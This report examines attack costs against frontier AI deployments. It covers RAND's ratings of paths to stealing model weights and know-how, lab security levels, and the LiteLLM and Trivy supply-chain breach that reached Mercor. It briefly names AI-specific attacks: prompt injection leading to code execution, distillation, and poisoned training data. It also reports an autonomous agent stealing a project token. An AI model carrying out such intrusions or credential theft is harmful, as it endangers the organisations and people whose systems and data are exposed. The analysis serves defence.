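# The cheapest ways to compromise a frontier AI deployment

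## What counts as a compromise and how its cost is measured

Frontier AI developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, train the most capable AI models. Deployers, a much larger group, are organisations that run products or services on those models. Both hold assets that criminals, competitors and foreign governments want, and both rely on staff, software and suppliers that outsiders can reach. A compromise happens when someone accesses, copies, alters or misuses one of these AI systems or its data without permission, even if they use a valid password. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a study from the research organisation RAND, treats an employee who passes a secret to an outsider as acting without authorisation, even if the employee was entitled to know it.

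Compromises differ enormously in price. *Information security considerations for AI and the long term future* (Ladish and Heim, 2022) describes two well-known cases. States paid millions of dollars for Pegasus, a tool from the software firm NSO Group that gave its users full control of a victim's iPhone. In 2020, hackers who were probably teenagers took over the Twitter accounts of Elon Musk and Bill Gates by manipulating a few Twitter employees. RAND's attacker classes cover an even wider range, from an amateur with $1,000 to a state with $1 billion. A company that cannot block every attack path, or route from an attacker's starting point to what the attacker wants, needs to know which paths are cheap.

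### The parts of a deployment

The most valuable single item is usually the files containing the model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. Whoever copies them can run the model on other machines. Large clusters of processors produce the weights during training, and the machines that answer users' requests then hold copies. OpenAI has pointed out that a model must be reachable online to be useful, which leaves it open to attack, as The Decoder's *OpenAI prepares its AI safety infrastructure for "advanced AI"* reports.

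Another asset is the source code that trains the model, serves it and turns it into products. Engineers test and install changes to that code through automated build pipelines, which hold their own secrets. OpenAI's *Securing Research Infrastructure for Advanced AI* (2024) explains that the company restricts who may start those pipelines for this reason.

Every researcher and engineer has accounts and a laptop. Ladish and Heim point out that many people need some access to a model to build it, citing the 31 authors listed on the paper that introduced GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model. They regard human operators as generally the weakest part of a computing system. An attacker can deceive a developer or a help-desk employee (social engineering) without finding any flaw in the software.

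Suppliers add more people and code. A developer may rent cloud machines, hire contractors, install outside software packages (dependencies) and send some customer records to firms that handle analytics or support. Customer data includes conversations, uploaded files and account details, and the developer, the deployer and a supplier may each hold copies.

Many deployers hold an API key rather than the model's weights. The key is a secret string that lets their software use the developer's paid service in their name, and anyone else who gets it can usually do the same. Finally, an attacker can target the model's input, which includes the user's request and any web pages, emails or documents the product feeds it, some of them written by strangers.

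### Six things an attacker may want

| Goal | What success gives the attacker | Where to look for it |
|---|---|---|
| Use of a restricted model | Answers from a model the attacker may not use or does not pay for | Customer and staff accounts, API keys, contractors' access |
| Customer data | Private conversations, files and contact details | Developer, deployer, suppliers |
| Internal documents and know-how | Plans, and methods for building better models | Documents, chat messages, people's heads |
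| Source code | Working programs, and a guide to their flaws | Code stores, laptops, build pipelines |
| The weights | A lasting copy of the model | Storage, serving machines |
| Control over what the model does | Forbidden answers, or actions that harm the model's user | The model's input, its training data, the software around it |

Being able to use a model is very different from having a copy of its weights. Developers sell access through an API partly to keep the two separate. OpenAI said this arrangement keeps the weights and source code under control, in a statement that appears in VentureBeat's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights*. A thief with a stolen API key can query the model but doesn't get the weights. The key's owner can end that access by canceling the key, but no one can revoke a copied weights file.

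Know-how also differs from weights in how widely it can be used. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call it algorithmic insights, and they argue that some of it is worth more than any one model because a better training method improves every later model. Their example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. A thief who had obtained the technique before publication would have had no model to run, but could have used it to improve any language model they were able to train. But a training recipe has little direct use for someone without the processors, data and engineers to carry it out, though such a thief might sell it.

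Know-how is also much easier to get out of a lab than weights are. Experts at the workshop behind the RAND study said that an idea as important as the attention mechanism of the transformer, the design behind today's language models, could leak through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party. OpenAI said in 2024 that access to its weight storage required approval from several people and expired after a set time, and that its research network blocked outgoing traffic to any address not on an approved list. A single bribed researcher might well fail to get the weights past those controls but could still explain a training method in conversation.

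The cheapest compromise therefore depends on the attacker's goal. An attacker who only wants a shop's chatbot to misbehave doesn't need the researcher or the dinner, because the chatbot reads whatever a visitor types. Trying this costs almost nothing, but it doesn't bring the attacker any closer to obtaining the model's weights.

### Counting the cost

The cost of an attack has five components: money, hours of work, skill, the access an attacker needs beforehand, and the risk of punishment. An attack may be low on one component and high on another. For example, stealing documents from inside a company takes little skill, but an outsider must first get hired or find someone who already works there.

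Testing laboratories have long scored attacks in a similar way. EURO-MILS's *Addendum to CEM* lists the five things that evaluators rate under Common Criteria, an international standard for certifying product security: elapsed time, expertise, knowledge of the target, window of opportunity and equipment. Under the scoring set out by GlobalPlatform (2026), an industry standards body, an attack that takes less than a week scores 1 for time, and one that takes more than six months scores 19. Expertise runs from 0 for a layman to 8 for several kinds of expert, so time can count for more than twice as much as expertise. Knowledge of the target runs from 0 for public information to 11 for the most critical secrets.

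None of the five factors accounts for the risk of prison. That makes sense in a laboratory, where the attackers have permission, but it is a serious gap for bribery and theft. In *How Much Security is Enough to Stop a Thief?*, Schechter and Smith (2003) fill this gap by multiplying the chance of conviction by the punishment's dollar value. *A Simulation Model of IS Security* traces the underlying idea, that criminals respond rationally to incentives, to the economist Gary Becker's 1968 work.

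To compare two paths, an analyst has to put a price on the hours, skill and access and add them to the cash. The result is a simple formula:

Expected cost per success = (cost per attempt ÷ chance of success per attempt) + expected penalty

Dividing by the success rate accounts for failed attempts. If an attack works one time in twenty, the attacker pays for twenty attempts on average. The expected penalty is the chance of conviction over the whole run of attempts, multiplied by the punishment. The formula assumes that attempts are alike and independent, and that the attacker can keep trying, which defenders try to prevent.

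Here is an example with invented numbers. An attacker wants a company's internal documents and is choosing between two paths.

| Invented figures | Bribing contractors | Buying stolen passwords |
|---|---|---|
| Cost per attempt | $5,000 | $300 |
| Chance of success per attempt | 1 in 4 | 1 in 100 |
| Cost of attempts per success | $20,000 | $30,000 |
| Chance of conviction | 10% | 1% |
| Punishment, in dollars | $400,000 | $400,000 |
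| Expected penalty | $40,000 | $4,000 |
| Expected cost per success | $60,000 | $34,000 |

For an attacker who risks prosecution, the passwords are the cheaper path. For an attacker in a country that will never prosecute, both penalties disappear and the bribe becomes cheaper, at $20,000 against $30,000 for the passwords. The order changes even though the company's defences are the same, so a ranking of attack paths always depends on the kind of attacker.

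A low cost per success does not guarantee a profit. Herley (2014) argues in *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale* that a criminal's costs include finding suitable victims and turning access into money, and that gains must be averaged over all attempts, including failures. Criminals who find suitable victims often fail to make money from them. One network of hijacked computers sent a third of the world's spam in 2010 and apparently earned its owners only $2.7 million. Someone who steals a frontier model's weights to use them faces a similar problem, because the model needs expensive machines to run. Spies and vandals can ignore this calculation because they may care only about getting in.

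Schechter and Smith model a thief who uses one unreported software flaw against victim after victim. They calculate the flaw's value to the thief by dividing the expected profit from a single theft by the chance that each use exposes the flaw. Defenders who double that chance therefore halve what the thief can expect to make, even if nobody ever catches the thief. When many organisations use the same software, the thief can spread the cost of finding a flaw across all of them, so a company is not safe merely because the flaw costs more to find than that company's secrets are worth.

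Price estimates also go out of date. *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) draws on more than 12,000 real attempts to use AI in cyberattacks. It concludes that the main danger is a collapse in the cost of stages that used to demand time and expertise. One such stage is the search for a zero-day, a flaw unknown to those who could fix it, which can take experts months. The paper's test scores, for Gemini 2.0 Flash, are long obsolete because models have since become far better at this work. An old estimate for a skilled technical attack is therefore probably too high, but there is no comparable reason to expect bribes to get cheaper.

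### Why the cheapest path matters more than the average

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that ten paths lead to the same secret. Nine cost $1 million each and one costs $5,000. The average is about $900,000, but the attacker takes the cheapest path and pays $5,000. If the company doubles the cost of the nine hard paths, the average nearly doubles, but the attacker's cost doesn't change.

Economists call this a weakest-link problem. Hal Varian, in *System Reliability and Free Riding*, illustrates it with a city wall. When the city's safety depends on the height of the wall at its lowest point, only work at that point helps, whereas extra work anywhere helps when safety depends on the builders' combined effort. In Varian's analysis of the weakest-link case, when all parties act in their own interests, the one with the least to gain from security relative to its costs sets the level for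 everyone, and adding more parties makes the system less reliable. A small supplier that would lose little if a developer's data leaked fits that description fairly well. Ross Anderson's chapter *Economics*, in the textbook *Security Engineering*, attributes many security failures more to wrong incentives of this general kind than to technical errors.

Strengthening the weakest point in a system leaves the next weakest exposed. When British banks introduced chip-and-PIN payment cards, they correctly expected domestic fraud with lost and stolen cards to fall. But according to *The Iterated Weakest Link*, an article in *IEEE Security & Privacy*, they did not foresee how quickly criminals would adapt. Fraudsters kept cloning British cards and withdrew the cash from foreign machines that lacked the new checks.

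A pure weakest-link theory cannot explain why, of the two billion people using the internet when Herley wrote, most ignored most security advice yet came to no regular harm. Florêncio and Herley (2011) argue in *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* that a criminal who attacks everyone at once faces the combined effort of all the targets and must make money on average across them. An attacker who spends effort on one victim at a time needs targets whose value is both visible and highly concentrated, as Herley argues in *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale*. Frontier developers meet both conditions about as well as any company could, so the weakest-link view fits them. It fits a small deployer less well, because the likelier threat there is someone who collects carelessly exposed API keys in bulk and will move on if the keys take too much work.

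Jaap-Henk Hoepman raises a different objection in *The Weakest Link Fallacy*. He argues that engineers do not build well-designed systems as chains. They build in spare strength, as they do with aircraft that can keep flying after losing an engine. Lohn (2026), in *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales*, shows how much this can achieve. If an attacker must get past *n* independent defences, and each fails with probability *p*, then the chance that at least one of *N* independent attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − *pⁿ*)*ᴺ*. With ten defences that each fail 43% of the time, five attempts have a one in a thousand chance of causing a breach. Lohn also considers attackers who learn from each failure. If each of fifteen defences takes twenty attempts to break, and each attempt has a 5% chance of being detected, the chance that any of 100,000 such attackers succeeds is below 5%.

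Both views can be right. Layers of defence multiply the cost of the path they protect, but an attacker can choose another path. Lohn's figures apply to an attacker who must get through all fifteen defences, and a contractor with a working login may already be past most of them.

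## RAND's estimates of which attackers can use which paths

RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (May 2024) examines which attackers could steal a frontier model's weights, and how. Sella Nevo wrote it with four RAND colleagues and Dan Lahav of the security firm Pattern Labs. The attackers range from an amateur with $1,000 to a state with $1 billion. The study estimates each attacker's chance of success, which the cost formula divides by, but does not put a price on each method.

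### How RAND made the estimates

RAND (2024) interviewed 32 experts. Fourteen worked at frontier AI companies, eight of them in security, and four more had previously worked at one. Six came from government national security work and six from the information security industry. Only two specialized in insider threats, which is a reason to trust the bribery scores less.

The RAND team compiled 38 attack vectors, meaning distinct methods that bring an attacker closer to the weights. It included a method if it found a real case of the method succeeding, if most experts who commented thought the method new but likely, or if several experts vouched for secret cases. Four of the nine categories cover ordinary hacking: running unauthorised code, abusing genuine passwords and keys, undermining the access control system, and bypassing that system. The other five cover AI-specific attacks, unusual access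 to networks (including eavesdropping), physical entry, supply-chain attacks, and human intelligence, which includes bribes, blackmail and planted job candidates.

The study then sorts attackers into five classes of operational capacity (OC).

| Class | People | Time | Budget for one operation | Typical attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One, with limited expertise | Several days | Up to $1,000 | Hobbyist |
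| OC2 | One capable professional | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Lone professional hacker |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, or an insider | Several months | Up to $1 million | Crime syndicate, disgruntled employee |
| OC4 | 100, with varied skills | A year | Up to $10 million | State-sponsored hacking group |
| OC5 | 1,000, years ahead of public knowledge | Years | Up to $1 billion | A leading state's top-priority operation |

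An insider usually has far less money and skill than a syndicate but starts with access that the syndicate lacks. RAND put them in one class because a company has to invest about as much to stop one as the other.

### The scores

For each vector and each class, the experts judged how likely a single attacker would be to succeed against a single target. Scores run from 1 to 5 in steps of 20 percentage points, so a 1 means a chance of up to 20% and a 5 means more than 80%. These are ten of the 38 rows:

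| Path | OC1 | OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social engineering | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Known software flaws that already have a fix | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Exposed passwords and keys | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Input that makes a model run harmful code | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Individual zero-days | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Outside code built into the company's software | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
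| Bribes and cooperation | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Suppliers who hold information | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Distillation | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Working out the weights from a model's answers | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

Amateurs score 3 on the first three rows, which all depend on someone at the target trusting a stranger, leaving a key in view or putting off an update. Such mistakes are common. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues repeat a figure from the 2024 study that 5.5 of every 1,000 code changes uploaded to GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code, contain an unprotected secret. Amateurs score 2 on seven more vectors in the full table, including badly configured systems, poorly guarded spare copies of data and planted devices, such as a $180 USB cable that gives an attacker remote control of the computer it plugs into. They score 1 on the remaining 28.

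Zero-days are much harder for a weak attacker to use than known flaws, but on this scale they are no harder for a crime syndicate. Money explains part of this difference. Individual zero-days sell for between $10,000 and $2.5 million, according to Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, so even the cheapest would use up an OC2 attacker's whole budget. States have other sources of zero-days. In Rodriguez and Harris's podcast interview *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models* (2024), Nevo points to a Chinese regulation that requires researchers and companies with a presence in China to report the flaws they find to the government, which passes them to its hacking units.

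Bribery has the sharpest jump in the table, from 1 for OC2 to 4 for OC3. An OC2 attacker has a budget of $10,000 and an OC3 attacker has $1 million, but the table doesn't show where between those budgets the score rises. An OC2 attacker could afford to bribe a contractor who would accept $5,000. The experts also had to consider whether the attacker would be willing to take the risks, so a lone hacker's low score may reflect fear of the police as much as the size of the bribe.

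Nevo's calculation of insider risk is more worrying than the scores. If 50 employees can read the weights and each independently has a 2% chance of leaking them, the chance that nobody leaks them is 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36%. With ten employees, it rises to 82%. Some of the experts insisted that a company can't secure its weights unless the number of people with access is in the low tens. Others thought a limit that low was unnecessary or unworkable.

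RAND gives outside code in the supply chain the same scores as an individual zero-day. Nevo told Rodriguez and Harris that machine-learning software is "shockingly insecure" even compared with other software. It has an enormous number of dependencies, and some widely used tools come with documented warnings against running them where security matters.

RAND gives mixed scores to attacks on the model itself. It estimates that even an amateur has some chance of getting code onto the company's machines through a model that can run programs. It judged copying the model through its answers to be hard for any attacker less capable than a state. RAND left out data poisoning and any prompt injection that doesn't lead to running code. It scored these attacks only as ways to get the weights, so the low scores don't apply to an attacker who just wants forbidden answers.

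### Judgements rather than prices

The scores give only a loose upper limit on an attacker's spending per success. An amateur who spends the full $1,000 on social engineering, with a 40% to 60% chance of success, pays roughly $1,700 to $2,500 per success. A syndicate that spends its full $1 million on bribery, with a 60% to 80% chance, pays about $1.3 million to $1.7 million. Attackers don't have to spend their whole budget, and a bribe could cost a hundredth of the syndicate's figure. These figures also leave out the expected penalty. "Success" in this table means one useful step towards the weights, and an attacker may need many more steps to obtain them.

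RAND assumed the victim was an average technology company with ordinary, widely available protection. Frontier developers are probably better protected, so the scores may exaggerate how easily an attacker could get into one. But RAND also gives reasons to think its estimates are too low. Most of the state operations its experts knew about never became public. States also reuse their tools. A flaw in the Chrome browser might cost $500,000 to buy or develop, but a state that already has one pays far less to use it again.

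Even a score of 1 can mean a serious risk. If ten independent attackers each have a 10% chance of success, there is a 65% chance that at least one gets through.

Each score reflects what the team called the "center of mass" of expert opinion, not a calculated average. Most experts commented on a minority of the vectors, and some gave ranges or remarks instead of numbers. The team discarded claims that known cases contradicted. The experts largely agreed about ordinary hacking, and they agreed more about weak attackers than about states. They differed widely over supply-chain attacks, physical entry and human intelligence. The scores for bribes and poisoned software, two of the paths where a cheap attack would matter most, are therefore among the least settled in the table.

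A bigger problem is that the experts gave their scores before AI agents could carry out intrusions. The table flags social engineering, password cracking and all five AI-specific vectors as likely to change very quickly. It doesn't flag zero-days, but in May 2025 Thiergart told AI researchers and policymakers that someone had used OpenAI's o3 model to find one in the Linux kernel (*Security*, 2025). The scores of 1 and 2 that weak attackers received for zero-days are almost certainly too low now.

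### Five levels of protection

RAND matched its attacker classes with five security levels (SLs). A system at SL1 can probably stop amateurs, and one at SL2 can probably stop most lone professionals. The levels continue up to SL5, where a company could plausibly claim to stop most top-priority operations by leading states.

SL1 consists of basics such as access logs and two-step login. SL2 keeps the weights on servers and off laptops, and adds outside testers and bug bounties. At SL3 the company runs a programme against insider threats, lets staff reach the weights only through software that makes copying difficult, and requires its suppliers to meet its own security standard. SL3 also requires two independent layers of security, rising to four at SL4 and eight at SL5. SL4 uses hardware to limit how fast data can leave the weight store. SL5 cuts the stored weights off from every outside network,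 and RAND concluded in 2024 that no one could yet achieve it.

The team generally placed a defence at the lowest security level whose attacker class scored above 1 on the relevant attack vector. Lone hackers scored 1 on bribery, so most defences against bribed staff first appear at SL3, and a company can fully meet SL2 while remaining vulnerable to bribery. RAND acknowledges the problem and calls insiders one of the biggest risks for a system at SL2.

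The experts mostly agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed fundamentally about the higher levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would hold off every attacker, including states, while others thought no system could seriously slow down a leading state that had made the theft a top priority.

### The 2026 extension to know-how

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues applied the same method to algorithmic insights in a study that RAND published on 20 July 2026. They drew on 20 experts, ten of whom met in San Francisco in May 2025 while the other ten sent in their assessments. The result is a list of 44 vectors in the same nine categories, six of them new. Five of the new ones involve watching, listening or talking:

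- former employees who take knowledge with them
- friendly conversation designed to draw out secrets
- surveillance from outside a building
- surveillance from inside it
- reading a screen over someone's shoulder

The sixth is poisoned training data that later makes a model leak what it knows.

A small secret is harder to keep than a large file. Frontier weights take up terabytes. If a company limits outgoing data to one megabyte a second (an invented figure), copying one terabyte takes more than eleven days, which gives the security team time to notice. A two-page description of a training method gets out in less than a hundredth of a second, so the limit is useless for protecting it. Experts in the 2024 study disagreed about whether such limits were worthwhile even for weights.

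Weights can also be kept in a few guarded places, but the people who build a model have to discuss its methods. A departing researcher still knows those methods after the company takes back their laptop and cancels their account. According to Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, former employees may not realise that something they know is a trade secret. Conferences increase the risk of disclosure because researchers go to them to talk about their work.

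The new ratings began as yes-or-no judgements, which the team converted to the five-point scale. The study refers readers to an appendix for the full scores, but the published appendix doesn't contain them, so the ratings can't be compared row by row with those from 2024. The paths that the text says experts considered open even to the weakest attackers include exposed credentials, badly configured systems, former employees, social engineering and compromised software packages.

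The last of these is a striking change from 2024, when outside code scored 1 for amateurs. Some of the difference may come from the target, because know-how is stored on researchers' own machines, where people install packages all the time, while weights are stored on servers. But Brass-Gershovich and colleagues attribute the high rating to how easily an attacker can exploit the open-source software that most AI development relies on, which applies to any target.

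The study's five insight security levels (ISL) depend mainly on compartments, which let each group of staff see only the secrets it needs. It follows a fictional researcher, Dr. Chen, who works on training data and has a question about another team's secret training recipe. In a company without compartments, a colleague pastes the whole recipe into a chat channel that dozens of people can read. At ISL2, the other team's leader sends her a summary instead. By ISL3, the two teams have code names, and software records the transfer and raises an alert. At ISL5, she doesn't know who works on the recipe, and she receives the summary on a storage device while two people watch.

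Each step slows research. ISL5 can involve on-site living quarters and limits on travel. The experts disagreed about whether such measures were worth it, and their backgrounds seem to have mattered. Some from conventional cybersecurity doubted that shielded rooms and soundproofing justified the expense, but most from intelligence work considered them essential for defending against states.

### Where the laboratories stand

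Public estimates of the labs' security levels are mostly informed guesses. Thiergart, who co-leads an industry group working towards SL5, said on 30 May 2025 that most frontier labs were finishing SL2 and moving into SL3. She thought a few might have started on SL4 and some were much lower. She stressed that this was her own estimate and that no lab had published its level.

Other outside assessments are close to hers. *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights* puts most labs at SL2 to SL3 and says that reaching SL5 could take five years of research. *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* guesses that OpenAI is slightly above SL2 and accepts Google DeepMind's statement that it has implemented SL2. *AI companies aren't planning to secure* notes that DeepMind's safety framework recommends up to SL4 for more capable models. That recommendation isn't evidence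 that the company can meet it. Estimates had risen slightly by 2026, when *Closing the AI Security Gap* described frontier companies as broadly at SL3.

There are reasons to doubt that last figure. SL3 is supposed to stop insiders, but *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* reports that Anthropic added an exclusion concerning insiders to its security standard just before it had to meet it. The article presumes that Anthropic could not have met the old version, which is a critic's inference. Even if that is wrong, a company that leaves insiders out has not reached SL3 as RAND defined it.

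*Closing the AI Security Gap* cites two security incidents. In 2023, a hacker reportedly got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and obtained private information about its technology. In April 2026, unauthorised users reportedly reached Anthropic's restricted Mythos Preview model through access given to a contractor. The second incident seems inconsistent with SL3's requirement that suppliers be as secure as the company itself. Neither incident is evidence that anyone could have copied the weights, because the hacker obtained technical information and the unauthorised users were only able to use the model.

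A single grade for a whole laboratory can therefore mislead. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect companies to protect different assets to different standards, for example by aiming for level 4 for weights and level 2 for know-how. They think many developers already have most of the measures at the two lowest insight levels. An attacker who wants a training method would face the lower standard for know-how, however well the company guards its weights.

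## LiteLLM and Mercor: a poisoned software package

In March 2026, a criminal group put malicious code into LiteLLM, a free software package that many AI companies use. The code stole passwords and keys from machines that installed it. One victim was Mercor, which supplies training data to OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. The thieves may have obtained some of those developers' know-how without attacking them directly. This is a supply-chain attack, which reaches a target through software or a supplier that the target trusts.

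### Why so many AI companies install LiteLLM

AI developers accept requests in different formats. LiteLLM translates between them, so a company can use more than 100 models through one interface and switch models without rewriting its software. Some engineers choose LiteLLM for that reason. *LiteLLM PyPI Package Hijacked* (2026) points out that others may have it without realising, because toolkits for building AI applications, such as DSPy and CrewAI, install it as a dependency. *LiteLLM Supply Chain Attack* (2026), a reconstruction of the incident by the security firm SOCRadar, puts LiteLLM's downloads at about 3.4 million a day. Many of these are automatic, because build pipelines often download packages again each time they run.

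LiteLLM needs a key for each model service it connects to. It also tends to run on machines that hold keys to a company's cloud accounts, databases and source code, so malicious code inside it can steal much more than access to AI models.

### From a security scanner to LiteLLM

TeamPCP, the group behind the attack, first took over Trivy, a free scanner from Aqua Security that checks software for known flaws. LiteLLM's engineers ran Trivy in their build pipeline without specifying a version, so the pipeline picked up the poisoned one.

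According to SOCRadar, an autonomous agent called hackerbot-claw had already broken into Trivy in late February, exploiting a configuration mistake to steal a token with wide powers over the project. A token is a string that works like a password. Aqua replaced its keys, but not all at once, and TeamPCP later used access that still worked.

| Date in 2026 (times in UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| Late February | The agent steals a token from the Trivy project |
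| 1 March | Aqua replaces its keys, but some access survives |
| 19 March, 17:47 | TeamPCP publishes a poisoned version of Trivy |
| 19 March, 18:05 | The earliest known theft of data from a Trivy user |
| 24 March, 10:39 | The first poisoned LiteLLM release appears |
| 24 March, 10:52 | A second release follows, which runs even if no program uses LiteLLM |
| 24 March, about 11:19 | PyPI, the public library of Python packages, blocks both releases |
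| 2 July | The FBI issues a warning about the campaign |
| 11–12 August | Security firms publish figures on the stolen data |
| 26 August | Australian police charge two alleged members of TeamPCP |

Accounts differ on how the poisoned releases reached PyPI. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) suggests that someone used a maintainer's account to upload them directly. CloudSEK, a security firm, concludes that LiteLLM's build pipeline published them after the poisoned scanner entered it. The difference hardly affects the attackers' costs, because in both versions the attackers got in through Trivy.

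LiteLLM says the exposure lasted about 40 minutes. NHS Digital's *LiteLLM PyPI Package Compromise*, an alert for British health services, says the package was blocked at 13:38, which would make it three hours. SOCRadar estimates that there were hundreds of thousands of automated installs in 40 minutes, which looks too high. At 3.4 million downloads a day, there would be about 94,000 downloads in that time, and some would be of older, clean versions.

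A bug in the attackers' code exposed the attack. The code kept starting new copies of itself until machines crashed, and engineers traced the crashes to LiteLLM. Trend Micro, another security company, thinks better-written code would have gone unnoticed and kept stealing secrets. Customers who ran LiteLLM's official packaged version were not affected, because it pinned its dependencies to specific versions.

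### The leak affecting 2,500 organisations

In August, CloudSEK reported that the campaign had exposed more than 2,500 companies and 434,000 build pipelines. A second firm, Hudson Rock, counted 433,909 files in a 153-gigabyte archive of the stolen data and matched 118,829 records to 2,488 company domains, according to InfoStealers' *Largest AI Supply Chain Breach of 2026*. CloudSEK's pipeline total is so close to Hudson Rock's file count that it probably refers to files. One pipeline can produce many files, so fewer pipelines may have been exposed. Hudson Rock could not identify the owners of many other files that contain secrets, and those organisations may have working passwords in the archive without knowing it.

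These figures are not a count of victims. CloudSEK describes them as "reconstructed exposure" and warns against treating every listed company as compromised. Its list includes the chipmaker NVIDIA and Amazon's cloud business, but a "high confidence" entry means that a file strongly matches a company, which doesn't prove that anyone used a stolen key. Australian police give a lower figure of more than 1,000 potentially compromised organisations and more than 500,000 stolen credentials, according to *Australian police arrest two men accused of widespread open-source software hacking* (Vicens, 2026).

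Most of the leak attributed to LiteLLM probably came from the Trivy scanner. SOCRadar examined records for 2,188 organisations and found that 2,085 of them (95%) were already losing data before 24 March. The poisoned LiteLLM releases did not yet exist, so those losses must have started earlier in the campaign, and the timing suggests they came through Trivy. The other 103 organisations first appear in the data on 24 March. Some of the 2,085 may have lost further keys through LiteLLM.

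The stolen keys remained useful long after PyPI removed the packages. SOCRadar found OpenAI API keys from 157 organisations and Amazon cloud keys from 321. TechRadar's *Massive supply-chain attack sees terabytes of data* reports that in August the researcher Kevin Beaumont found some stolen keys still worked, even though the organisation concerned insisted it had replaced them. A broker was also offering the data for sale on Telegram.

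In one of the clearest cases of harm, attackers took about 92 gigabytes of compressed data from a European Commission cloud account. CERT-EU, the EU's computer emergency team, assessed with high confidence that they had used the Trivy stage of the campaign to get in.

### What Mercor lost

Mercor recruits experts in fields such as medicine, law and literature to produce data that improves AI models. The three-year-old company was valued at $10 billion when it confirmed the breach, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup*. Mercor said in a statement that it was "one of thousands of companies" affected by the LiteLLM compromise (Briefly, *Meta Pauses Work With Mercor After LiteLLM-Linked Data Breach*).

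OffSeq (2026), a threat-tracking service, reports that the thieves took about four terabytes of data, including source code, user databases and biometric identity documents. They reportedly entered with stolen credentials for Mercor's VPN, the private connection staff use to reach company systems. This would fit the rest of the campaign, in which malicious code collected keys and people used them later.

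If the thieves started on 24 March and finished by 1 April, when OffSeq described the theft, they copied data at an average of about six megabytes a second. A developer that restricted outgoing data as little as Mercor apparently did could lose model weights of the same size in about a week.

It is still unclear who took the data. The extortion group Lapsus$ claimed responsibility, according to the OECD's *Supply Chain Attack on LiteLLM Exposes AI Data, Disrupts Industry Partnerships* (2026), but GRC Report's *Meta Hits Pause on Mercor* says the evidence points to TeamPCP. Both groups could have been involved. Security experts cited in Krebs's *Two Alleged 'TeamPCP' Hackers Arrested in Australia* (2026) see TeamPCP as a loose mix of criminals from several gangs who sometimes work together.

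Meta suspended its work with Mercor while OpenAI and Anthropic investigated, according to The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026). OpenAI did not halt its projects. Benzinga reported that OpenAI said the breach did not affect its users' data, but that it was checking whether its own training datasets had leaked. The breach also exposed the personal information of Mercor's contractors. Five of them filed lawsuits, according to AI Directory, and The Next Web reports that a class action covers more than 40,000 people.

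Neither Mercor nor its customers have publicly confirmed what the files reveal about the AI developers. OODA Loop mentions unconfirmed reports that the thieves obtained customers' datasets and details of secret projects, and The Next Web describes the exposed material as training methods. The tasks a developer orders from a data supplier could suggest which skills it wants its next model to have, and its marking instructions could show what it considers a good answer. Halborn, a security firm, warns that knowing how OpenAI collects training data could help someone corrupt that data. Halborn also links the breach to unauthorised users working out how to reach Anthropic's restricted Mythos Preview model.

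RAND's 2024 scores made attacks through suppliers who hold information look difficult, but those scores were for attackers trying to reach model weights, which Mercor did not need to hold. A supplier needs to know what its customers want built, however, and Mercor was working for at least three large AI developers at once.

### The second LiteLLM compromise

After March, LiteLLM rebuilt its release pipeline with isolated environments and stricter checks. On 21 October 2026, an unidentified attacker got another poisoned version onto PyPI. *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Wang, 2026) gives the company's explanation. In May, a file containing the master key to an internal tool was in a public code repository. Staff quickly removed the file and noted that they needed to cancel the key, but they never did. The attacker used the key on 10 October and gained owner-level control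 of all the company's code on GitHub.

The new checks were of limited use against someone with that much power. LiteLLM had loosened its rules for approving releases that same week, but Wang acknowledges that the attacker could have removed the rules anyway.

The package stayed on PyPI for almost two hours. The security company Wiz estimated that it was downloaded about 49,000 times (Martin, 2026, *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users*). Within four and a half hours of the upload, the attacker was testing stolen Amazon cloud keys to see which AI models the keys gave access to. Wiz recognised this as a common way for criminals to run AI services at a victim's expense. By 26 October, no affected organisation had publicly confirmed a breach.

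LiteLLM said the attacker took tokens belonging to the organisation's owner and two engineers, as well as tokens for several internal systems, and searched mainly for keys to AI model services. The company revoked all its tokens in response.

TeamPCP's campaign reached other companies that matter to AI development. SOCRadar lists the French model developer Mistral AI among the campaign's targets. Krebs reports that in May TeamPCP claimed to have compromised at least 3,800 of GitHub's own code repositories, after a GitHub developer installed an infected extension.

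A package can also leak secrets without an attack. Halborn notes that in spring 2026, Anthropic accidentally exposed the source code of Claude Code, its programming tool, through a file in a public package.

### The cost per victim

TeamPCP's spending isn't publicly known, but the campaign clearly took skill. It spread through five systems for distributing or building software, and Trend Micro ranks it among the most sophisticated publicly documented campaigns of its kind. Austin Larsen of Google's threat intelligence group calls TeamPCP "a peer community of individually-skilled actors". But the two men police charged are only 21 and 23, and the bug that crashed victims' machines was careless. The group probably belongs with the crime syndicates in RAND's OC3 class, which scored 4 for attacks through outside code.

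The attackers paid for most of this work only once, however many organisations installed the software. If *F* is the fixed cost of the campaign, *n* the number of victims and *v* the extra work on each one, then:

Cost per victim = *F* ÷ *n* + *v*

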